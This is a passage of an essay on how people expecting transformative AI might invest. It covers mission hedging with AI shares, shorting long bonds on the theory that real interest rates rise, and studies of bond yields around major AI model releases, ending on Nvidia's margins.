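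Mission hedging also has to beat the donor's other uses for the money. Dickens compared it with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, which should earn more at the same level of risk. If that portfolio is expected to earn 5 percentage points more than AI shares, AI shares have to do 5 points better than usual just to match it, even when AI progress is fast. Hedging did better under some of the assumptions Dickens tried, especially if AI progress was very uneven from year to year. It also looked better for donors who can't or won't borrow. Overall, Dickens estimated a 70% chance that safety donors should not move more money into mission hedges.

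Those figures are old. Dickens complained that few companies worked only on AI, and that AI research had little effect on the share prices of giants like Google. Donors can now buy shares in Anthropic, which should follow AI more closely than a semiconductor index did in the 2010s, but there is far too little trading history to measure the correlation. Dickens thought the best argument for buying AI shares was that investors might be underestimating AI, in which case a donor should buy them to make money rather than to hedge.

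Mission hedging also creates a conflict of interest. A safety donor whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price has a reason to play down the risks or oppose a pause in AI development. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to AsiaOne. This removes the personal motive, but a fund that holds AI shares still has more to give away when AI companies do well, which gives the people who depend on its grants a similar conflict.

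The money may also come too late. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year, donors could have only months to find good projects, hire people and get results.

A fall in AI shares would cut safety funding. Mission hedgers accept having less money when AI slows down, but AI shares can also crash while the technology keeps improving, because of a recession, higher interest rates or disappointing profits. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value during 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Anthropic's shares also halved, the co-founders' $112 billion pledge would shrink to $56 billion, and charities that had hired staff expecting the money might have to lay them off just as AI was speeding up.

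## Betting that interest rates will rise

People have little reason to save if AI is about to make everyone rich or kill everyone. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise in either case, because borrowers have to offer more interest when fewer people want to lend. Someone who bets on higher rates doesn't have to know whether AI will turn out well, unlike someone who buys shares, which would be worthless if humanity went extinct.

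### The interest-rate formula

Suppose a person spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year because AI will make the economy grow by 30%. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar next year is 1/1.3, or 77%, as useful to them as a dollar now. Suppose they also care 1% less about next year just because it is later. They will lend a dollar only if they get back at least 1.01 × 1.3 = $1.31 after inflation. If everyone is in the same position, the real interest rate must be about 31%. With ordinary growth of 2%, the same calculation gives 1.01 × 1.02 = $1.03, or a rate of 3%.

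Now suppose growth stays at 2%, but there is a 10% chance that everyone dies before the loan is due. The lender needs $1.03/0.9 = $1.14 for each dollar lent, so the rate is about 14%.

The general formula is approximately

*r* = *ρ* + *σg* + *δ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *δ* is the annual risk of extinction. The preference parameter *σ* measures how quickly extra money loses its usefulness as people get richer. It equals 1 under logarithmic utility. If it were 2, a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, and 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 61%.

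The formula applies to extinction, but not to every catastrophe. A disaster that left survivors poor would make savings more valuable to them, so fear of it should lower real rates.

In practice nobody is certain about AI, and that uncertainty greatly affects the value of long-term bonds. If a bond pays $100 in 30 years and transformative AI arrives well before then, the owner will be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. A buyer is therefore paying almost entirely for the chance that AI doesn't arrive in that time. If that chance drops from 100% to 50%, the bond loses about half its value, which raises its yield by roughly 2.4 percentage points.

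Chow and colleagues built a fuller model, in which AI either raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year or, with a 15% chance, kills everyone. The table gives its results for several timelines. In the last two rows, the same annual chance of AI arriving continues after the first five or ten years.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% within about 20 years | 0.5 points |
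| 20% within about 20 years | 1.1 points |
| 45% within about 20 years | About 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13 points |

In this model, the 30-year interest rate depends surprisingly little on whether AI is safe. With the 45% timeline, the rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

### Growth and interest rates in the data

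To test the link between real interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-protected government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with data going back as far as 1985. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate was −0.2% in Britain and 1.6% in the United States, which on their fitted line correspond to future growth of 0.7% and 2.6% a year.

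The American ten-year real rate had reached 2.91% by December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). On the same line, that would correspond to growth of about 4% a year, which is similar to the boom of the late 1990s and far below 30%. But the line is a weak guide because the 10- and 20-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. It is also weak because none of these countries has come close to 30% growth.

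The academic version of the argument has better evidence. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) add professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds. They also use surprising news about patents to test whether higher expected growth causes higher rates, and find that it does. Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 revision, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, in which medium-term real rates rise with expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier studies, which used short-term rates or cruder measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

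There is almost no direct evidence about how extinction risk affects saving. The best substitute comes from people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment let them expect longer lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. It seems reasonable that people who expect to die early save less, but a diagnosis is much easier to believe than a forecast about AI.

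### What current rates imply

When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or investors were badly wrong and long-term bonds were far too expensive. They leaned towards the first explanation. By their rough estimate, a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of US government bonds by at least $1 trillion, and they doubted that professional investors would ignore a mistake that big.

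Rates have risen a lot since. At an auction in August 2026, the government's 30-year inflation-protected bond sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). (TIPS stands for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities.)

The chance of AI implied by today's rate depends on what the rate would be without AI. Chow and colleagues' model puts that baseline at 2.8%, which would leave less than 0.2 percentage points for AI to explain and imply a 3% or 4% chance that it arrives within 20 years. But the model's estimate was already too high in 2022, when the actual rate was 1.6%. If 1.6% is the right baseline and AI explains the whole increase of about 1.4 points since then, the implied chance is roughly 25%. That is probably too high, since rates have risen for other reasons as well. By comparison,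 someone who sees a 50% chance within ten years would expect a 30-year real rate of about 8%.

Ten-year bonds are a better test of very short timelines than 30-year bonds. Suppose investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would arrive within five years and a 50% chance that it never would. The 30-year yield would rise by only about 2.4 points, because the whole loss is spread over 30 years. If AI brought 30% growth, the ten-year yield would rise by more than five points. The actual ten-year real yield is below 3%, so it is hard to believe that bond investors share the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

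Basil Halperin still thinks market prices contradict the most dramatic forecasts. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, he notes that the 30-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks growth of 10% or more would push rates up so much that nobody could miss it. An increase in growth from 2% or 3% to 5% would also be astounding, but he thinks it would be hard to detect in interest rates. Bond yields are therefore evidence against an imminent explosion in growth, but they provide little evidence about whether AI will produce a very good decade.

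### Better goods and a race to save

Higher growth might not reduce saving if AI also creates better things to buy. Nicholas Decker makes this objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 post on Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution. If a dollar will buy something much more valuable in the future, people may want to save more now, and real rates could fall.

Suppose people will be 30% richer next year, but new medicines will make each dollar 40% more useful than it would otherwise be at that level of wealth. A lender then needs only 1.01 × 1.3/1.4 = $0.94 back for each dollar, a real rate of about −6%. For rates to fall like this, the new goods have to be very good, and they have to be things people buy. If AI made a longevity drug free, nobody would need to save for it. Decker's objection also doesn't affect the extinction half of the argument. Still, it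 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer AI timelines from bond yields, and according to Andrews and Farboodi, the appendix to the 2026 revision lists models with new goods among those in which faster growth needn't raise real rates.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, gives a different reason for interest rates to rise. In the model, AI takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

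Each household in the model therefore tries to accumulate more capital than the others beforehand. Since the households are identical, they all save more and none ends up richer than the rest.

A rush to save would raise interest rates because capital earns a return and also brings a claim on future AI labour, while a bond only pays interest. If capital earns 3% and the claim is worth another 7% a year, nobody will hold a bond that pays less than 10%. Maresca compares the model's first-year rates with and without the race under two sets of timelines, one based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's and the other on Metaculus's, which give AI a better chance of arriving soon.

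| Timeline | One-year rate without the race | One-year rate with it | 30-year rate without the race | 30-year rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Without the race, expected growth barely affects the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. Someone betting only on growth or extinction should therefore use long-term bonds.

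The size of Maresca's effect isn't believable. Households in the model start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on bonds not counting towards a household's share of AI labour. If owners could swap their bonds for capital just before AI arrived, or if political influence depended on total wealth, bonds wouldn't need to pay so much extra. Maresca has since built another model in which AI lowers rates, as described in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

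### The payoff on a long bond

The simplest long bond is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment when it matures. At a real yield of 3%, an inflation-protected bond that pays $100 of today's purchasing power in 30 years costs 100/1.03³⁰ = $41.20. The table shows how a sudden change in yield would affect its price.

| New real yield | New price | Change in price | Result for someone who shorted $10,000 |
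|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $74.19 | +80% | −$8,010 |
| 2% | $55.21 | +34% | −$3,400 |
| 4% | $30.83 | −25% | +$2,520 |
| 5% | $23.14 | −44% | +$4,380 |
| 8% | $9.94 | −76% | +$7,590 |

The short seller gains less from each further rise in the yield, because the bond's price can't go below zero, and loses more from each further fall. Suppose an investor expects the yield either to rise by two points or to fall by one. To expect a profit, even before costs, they must put the chance of the rise above about 44%. A 40% chance of transformative AI would therefore not be enough, even if AI were certain to cause the rise.

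An ordinary 30-year bond is less sensitive to changes in interest rates, since its owner gets regular interest payments. If the bond yields 5.3%, a two-percentage-point rise in its yield would cut its price by about 24%, and a one-point fall would increase it by about 17%.

Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds. This trade has worked since 2022. A 30-year inflation-protected zero-coupon bond bought at the end of 2022, at a yield of 1.6%, would have lost about a quarter of its real value by August 2026 if its yield had risen to match that of the new 30-year bond. A short seller would have made that much before costs. But this is poor evidence for the theory, since yields could have risen just as far without AI.

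### Shorting, puts and fixed-rate loans

The cheapest way to make this bet is to avoid long-term bonds. An investor who moves from ten-year to two-year government bonds gives up little interest. EconoTimes put the yields at 5.07% and 4.86% in early December 2026, a difference of $21 a year on $10,000. If long-term rates rise, the investor avoids most of the loss and can then reinvest at the higher rate, but doesn't make the large profit that a short seller would.

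A short seller can bet against individual bonds or a bond fund. Chow and colleagues suggest LTPZ, a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds that trades like a share. The short seller's main running cost is paying the lender the interest on the borrowed bonds. Ordinary 30-year government bonds yielded 5.295% on November 23 (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). At that yield, someone who shorts $10,000 of the bonds owes about $530 a year, plus a borrowing fee.

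The net cost depends on what the broker pays on the cash from the sale. If the broker pays 4%, the short seller gets $400 back and the net cost is $130 a year. If the broker pays nothing, the yield has to rise by about 0.36 points every year to cover the interest. In that case, an investor who is right about AI but five years early could spend more than a quarter of the original position on interest.

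Inflation-protected bonds aren't cheaper to short. If the real yield stays at 3% and consumer prices rise by 2.5%, a zero-coupon inflation-protected bond gains about 5.6% in a year, and the short seller loses that much.

Yields also swing enough to force out a leveraged investor. The 30-year yield rose from 4.632% in February 2026 to 5.664% on October 5, then fell to 5.295% seven weeks later. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond had moved by the same amount, someone who shorted the bond at the October peak would have lost about 11%. An investor with 3x leverage would have lost a third of their money, without any change in the outlook for AI.

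Some funds short bonds for the investor, who then can't lose more than they put in. Chow and colleagues list TBF, which bets against long-term government bonds, and two leveraged versions, TBT and TTT, which aim for two and three times the effect. These multiples apply to each day's movement, so the leveraged funds can lose money when bond prices rise and then fall back. If bonds rise by 10% one day and return to their starting price the next, a fund with three times the effect loses 30% and then gains 27.3%, which turns $100 into $89. Real daily movements are much smaller, but over years these losses can use up a good part of the profit.

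Put options also limit the loss. Suppose a fund of long-term government bonds trades at $80 a share, and the right to sell it at $70 during the next year costs $2 (these prices are invented). If yields rise by two points and the fund falls to $61, the put is worth $9 and the buyer makes $7. If yields rise by only half a point, the fund falls to about $74 and the put expires worthless. If the two-point rise doesn't come until the fifth year, someone who has bought a new put every year has spent $10 to collect $9.

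A fixed-rate loan is a bet on higher rates that many people can make without a brokerage account. Suppose someone borrows $100,000 at 6% and agrees to repay it in equal yearly instalments of about $7,265 over 30 years. If the rate on new loans then rises to 9%, those instalments are worth about $74,600 at the new rate. The borrower has gained more than $25,000, as long as they kept the money somewhere safe or would have needed to borrow anyway. If rates fall instead, American homeowners can usually repay their mortgage early and take out a cheaper one.

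The borrower doesn't need other investors to change their minds before AI arrives. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow at a real rate of zero. If this person borrows $10, they expect to repay $5 on average. They would want to borrow at any real rate below 100%, provided their income stayed the same. The post suggests that people who fear AI could use such loans to fund safety research now.

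But the loan is a bad bet if AI takes away the borrower's wages without killing anyone. The instalments are still due, and the lender may take the house. A borrower who keeps the money in short-term government bonds can keep paying for longer than one who gives it away, but the bonds may earn less than the loan costs.

### Inflation and government debt

Most of these trades use ordinary government bonds, whose yields also depend on expected inflation. A short seller could make money because investors expect more inflation, even if investors' views on AI haven't changed. The short seller could also be right about AI and make nothing. If AI raised the real rate by two points but made goods so cheap that expected inflation fell by two points, ordinary bond yields wouldn't move, and only a short position in inflation-protected bonds would make money.

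Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has called AI "structurally disinflationary" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*). He thinks it will let the Fed keep real interest rates lower without causing inflation. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise real rates, because companies will borrow to invest in it and households that expect higher wages will save less. An investor who shorts bonds could therefore be right about AI timelines and still lose money for years if Warsh's view guides policy.

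In 2026, ordinary yields didn't rise mainly because of higher expected inflation. DoubleLine's *The parallel rise in real and nominal yields* (2026) notes that the ordinary 30-year yield rose closely in line with the inflation-protected one. Inflation may still have caused both rises, since investors expect central banks to respond to it by raising real rates. TipsWatch attributes most of the year's rise in real yields to an inflation shock.

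Government debt could also explain the rise in interest rates. When a government borrows more, it may have to offer higher yields to find enough lenders, and investors may also want compensation for the risk that it won't repay in full. Christensen and Rudebusch studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Its movements in the three days around each of 52 pieces of news about the federal budget added up to only about a fifth of that increase. AI news doesn't explain the rest, since the natural rate tended to fall around major AI releases.

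The authors call the remaining increase a puzzle. They suggest that investors may react to debt and AI too gradually for the effect to show up in three-day windows, or that the cause is a worldwide change in saving and investment. A short seller therefore can't tell from a rise in yields whether other investors are starting to expect short timelines. If the rise has another cause, the position could lose its profit when that cause fades, and the rise due to AI might still be years away.

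The government can also push yields down. TipsWatch reports that the Treasury briefly cut 30-year yields by about 0.09 percentage points in August 2026 by buying its own bonds. That small drop would raise the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by less than 3%. But if AI pushed real rates towards 8%, a government with a debt about as large as its economy would face an enormous interest bill and have a strong reason to intervene on a much larger scale.

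## How bonds have moved on AI news

News of faster AI progress should raise long-term real interest rates if it makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction. But Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases, so someone shorting bonds because they expected transformative AI would usually have lost money in those weeks.

### Thirty release dates

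The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. On each date Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. The two economists chose these labs because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They tracked bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it.

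Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds showed the same pattern. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did at other times. This is a little odd, since good news about AI and lower interest rates should both have helped them.

Many of the release windows overlap, because 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. If a trading day comes ten days after one release and five days before another, a simple average counts that day's movement twice. Andrews and Farboodi instead used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases.

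### Telling a pattern from luck

Bond yields move all the time, so they could have fallen around these dates by chance. To check this, the economists ran a permutation test, in which they placed 30 imaginary releases on random trading days, with the same number in each year as in reality, and measured how yields changed around them. They repeated this 5,000 times. If very few of the imaginary sets show a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

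The permutation test assumes that labs choose their release dates independently, but a lab may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test allows for this. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so that ChatGPT's release might line up with yields from the following summer. Because this test needs 199 days of data after the last release, it could use only 22 of the 30 dates.

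The economists also sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for general AI changed in the surrounding weeks. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases, which they count as good news about the speed of AI progress, and later around the other 13.

The table gives the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields and the test's other assumptions held. The figures account for the economists looking at many bonds. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%.

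| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days either side | Time-shift test, 15 days either side | Time-shift test, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news for AI progress | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news for AI progress | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The result for all releases together is fairly weak, and over the longer window luck could explain it. The evidence from the good-news releases is much stronger. The size of the news also seems to matter. Over the shorter window, changes in the Metaculus date and in the ten-year inflation-protected yield had a rank correlation of 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters made the largest shifts to earlier dates. Over the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

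Bad news didn't raise yields, although it should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the good-news ones. However, most of those increases came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was soon above 95% and had little room to rise.

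### Slower growth or fewer extremes

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to work out what investors might have learned from a release. They looked at the real interest rate that bond prices imply for loans starting ten years in the future. The average release lowered this rate by about 0.098 percentage points, compared with ordinary dates.

If the preference parameter in the previous section's interest-rate formula is 2, the fall in rates would mean that investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. It could also mean that they cut their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points per release. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates by making people save more, but it explained very little of the change.

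The total effect is hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the model implies a total fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or of 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. Unless other news kept raising that chance between releases, it must have started at 2.93% a year or higher, which amounts to at least 59% or so over 30 years. Hardly any bond investor can have believed that in November 2022, when the 30-year real yield was only about 1.6%.

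A change in the chance of extreme outcomes can't fully explain the moves either. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a lower chance of it should raise both prices by the same percentage. But ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones at long maturities, perhaps because investors expected less inflation. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline for nine-year bonds and stronger for longer ones.

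### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in this sample are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1, and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones from late 2022 to August 2025.

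Fifteen trading days after a release, the 30-year government yield had fallen by 0.13–0.18 percentage points if the release was closed and risen by 0.11–0.15 points if it was open. Björkegren found an average effect of roughly zero across all 47 releases. The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of release is stronger.

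Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese labs. Neither fact seems to explain the gap, since Björkegren found no meaningful difference between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open models. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's results. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

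One possible reason for the gap is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and these companies may borrow to do it. Another is that closed models concentrate profits in a few firms, while open ones spread the benefits. In either case, a bond trader would need to forecast which kind of AI will advance as well as how fast.

### Bond buyers who miss the boom

Faster growth doesn't have to raise interest rates if the people who buy safe bonds don't share in it. Suppose the economy is about to grow by 11%, but all the gains will go to people who own shares in AI companies. A worker who owns no shares expects to spend 3% less next year because AI threatens their job. By the calculation in the previous section, this worker will lend a dollar today for as little as $0.98 next year (1.01 × 0.97), a real rate of about −2%.

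Caleb Maresca built a model on this idea in 2026. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, the safe interest rate in the model falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The average extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 to more than 20 percentage points. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

Shareholders who expect to be much richer would normally borrow from the worried workers, which would push rates up again. For rates to stay down, something has to discourage that borrowing, such as the risk of owing money after a crash in AI shares. The result therefore depends on how risky AI wealth is and how easily people can borrow against it. In Maresca's 2025 model, by contrast, a race to own capital before AI arrived pushed rates up sharply. Maresca has thus reached opposite predictions from two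 plausible assumptions about who gets the gains, so the theory behind shorting bonds is far from settled.

Unequal gains could also explain Björkegren's result. If investors expect closed models to enrich a few shareholders and open models to help many more people, yields should fall after news of closed models and rise after news of open ones.

### Rich people's savings

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) gives a different reason for low rates. AI does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital. These owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer, and accept a lower return on their savings.

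In the model's long-run state, the interest rate equals *ρ*/(1 + *θW*), where *ρ* is impatience, *W* is the owners' wealth and *θ* measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If *ρ* is 4% and *θW* is 1, the rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth then triples, *θW* becomes 3 and the rate drops to 1%.

But interest rates rise before they fall. The economy reaches the richer state only if investors are too optimistic for a while and pay for a huge amount of construction. During this boom, their demand for funds pushes rates up. If their optimism fades too soon, the economy returns to where it started.

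A long-term yield can fall even while short-term rates are rising, because it reflects the average short-term rate expected over the bond's life. If the real rate is 5% for five years and 1% for the next 25, a 30-year bond should yield about 1.7%, below the 2% before the boom. Caballero cites the falls in long-term yields around AI releases as consistent with the model. But the model also implies that short-term yields should have risen, and Andrews and Farboodi found that the inflation-protected yields with the shortest maturities fell most around good-news releases. The model may still be right about the long run, but it doesn't fit the short-term yields well.

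### A safer government

AI could also lower yields by making the government more likely to pay its debts without resorting to inflation. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending doesn't. Using official budget estimates, they calculate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care.

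By the same arithmetic, faster growth helps the government. An extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt, which is worth about $32 trillion. If investors fully priced this in, ordinary yields would fall by about 0.7 points. This calculation already allows for faster growth raising real interest rates. The post also gives a fall of about one point for the same scenario, so neither figure is very exact.

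The investment manager PIMCO found some support for this account. It estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases came from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Investors might demand less if they worried less about the government's finances. But the price of insurance against a US government default mostly didn't change around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. The account also doesn't easily explain Björkegren's result, since productivity gains from open models should raise tax revenue too.

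The government might not keep the extra money. Kung and Paron themselves note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* points out that discretionary spending and many benefit programmes have grown in line with the economy for at least three decades. AI could even worsen the budget. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a Brookings study in which disruptive AI leaves about 6 million fewer Americans in work by 2036, and many of those without jobs would need public support.

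For someone who expects transformative AI, the most important limit on this effect is that the government can't do better than repay its debts in full. If worry about the budget adds one percentage point to yields, removing that worry entirely can lower them by only one point. Under logarithmic utility, an increase in growth from 2% to 10% would raise real rates by about eight points if everyone shared in the gains. A safer budget could therefore outweigh the upward pressure on rates from a modest productivity boom, but probably not from explosive growth.

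### How solid the pattern is

Thirty events are very few for a market this busy, and they are not fully independent because their windows overlap. Each window covers 30 trading days on either side of a release, so an average trading day falls inside about two of them. The regression separates the effects properly only if every release has a similar effect and the effects add together.

Other news may also have moved yields. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, and frightened investors tend to buy government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they left out any single date. When they left out certain combinations of two or three dates, yields still fell around good news, but the fall was no longer statistically significant. The result for long-term bonds held when they controlled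 for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It also held when they drew the imaginary release dates from days with other scheduled events, such as central bank meetings and government bond auctions.

The timing is harder to interpret because yields usually started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Information may have leaked, since labs often give outsiders early access. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But two or three weeks is a long time for a leak to move the bond market without anyone noticing, and yields would look the same if labs had happened to release models while rates were already falling. Kung and Paron report a more reassuring result from an earlier sample of 17 releases, where most of the movement came close to the release. The ten-year yield in that sample fell by 0.066 points within a three-day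 window and 0.09 points over 15 days.

It seems more likely than not that closed-model releases have lowered long-term yields. The evidence that faster AI progress in general lowers them is weaker, because the results for open-weight releases suggest the opposite.

### Down on release days, up over the years

PIMCO tracked the real interest rate that investors expect for the five-year period starting five years ahead. Between January 2023 and PIMCO's 2026 analysis, this rate rose by about one percentage point. It had a net fall of about one point across the 43 days when a major lab released a new model, and a net rise of about two points across all other days. A fall in yields around AI releases therefore doesn't mean that AI has lowered yields overall.

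AI may have caused part of that rise. Investors also learn about AI between lab releases, such as when technology companies borrow to build data centres. By early June 2026 these companies had raised $250 billion in debt that year, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Analysts told Reuters that the building boom contributed to a sell-off in May that took the 30-year yield to its highest level since 2007.

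New corporate bonds compete with government bonds for the same savings. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI companies' borrowing could add the equivalent of up to $360 billion of ten-year bonds to the market in 2026, about an eighth of what the US Treasury would add. In August, the market strategist Ed Yardeni, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that investors were so keen on AI companies' bonds that the companies barely had to offer extra interest, and that the government had to pay more instead. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists AI borrowing as one of many causes of rising Treasury yields, and yields were also rising in most other large rich economies.

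A bond short seller gains from the borrowing that funds AI construction as long as the construction continues, even if AI later disappoints. If an AI crash stopped the construction, yields could fall, and the short seller would lose money for a reason that has little to do with when transformative AI will arrive.

### Right about AI, wrong about bonds

Someone who shorts bonds and is right about AI may therefore lose money first. Suppose an investor shorts $10,000 of 30-year zero-coupon bonds at a yield of 5%. If a new closed model lowers the yield by 0.15 points, in line with Björkegren's estimate, the investor loses about $440. Three such releases in a row would cost about $1,300 unless other news pushed yields back up.

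The investor can't easily avoid these losses by closing the position before each release. Yields have tended to start falling two or three weeks beforehand, when outsiders may not know the date. The investor also may not be able to tell whether a release counts as good news until forecasters have reacted to it.

Over a longer period, the result depends on how AI changes the economy. The 30-year inflation-protected bond from the previous section yields 3%. Someone who shorts $10,000 of it gains $7,590 if the yield rises to 8% and loses $3,400 if it falls to 2%. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance that AI causes explosive growth and pushes the yield to 8%, a 60% chance of a more ordinary AI boom in which richer savers and a safer government budget push it down to 2%, and a 20% chance that nothing changes. The investor should expect to lose about $520 on average, despite being 80% sure of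 an AI boom. If that 80% stays fixed, the chance of explosive growth must be above about 25% for the trade to be profitable on average, even before costs.

The yield could also do both, falling to 2% while AI is merely very profitable, then jumping to 8% once investors see that growth is exploding. An investor who can afford to lose only $3,000 would have to close the position before the jump. One who can afford larger losses would eventually make a large profit, though perhaps too late to use much of it.

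## Buying listed companies that supply or use AI

Most people who expect transformative AI soon would think of buying AI shares before they thought of shorting bonds. If AI takes over most human work, the companies that make its chips, run its data centres or use it well should sell much more. But a company can charge far more than its costs only while customers can't get the same thing elsewhere, and AI that does skilled work cheaply would make many products easier to copy. An investor choosing shares therefore has to guess what will still be scarce once transformative AI exists.

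### Chip designers and manufacturers

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ended October 25, 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts its gross margin at 74.8%, so about $75 of every $100 in sales was left after the cost of making the products.

Margins like that can last only if good chip designs stay scarce, and some of Nvidia's biggest customers already design their own. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists several examples, including Alphabet's contracts to supply several gigawatts of its own chips and Anthropic's commitment to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's. AI that could design chips as well as Nvidia's engineers would let many more companies compete. If a chip costs $25 to make and competition cuts its price from $100 to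 $50, the gross profit on each one drops from $75 to $25. Nvidia would then have to sell three times as many chips to earn the same gross profit.

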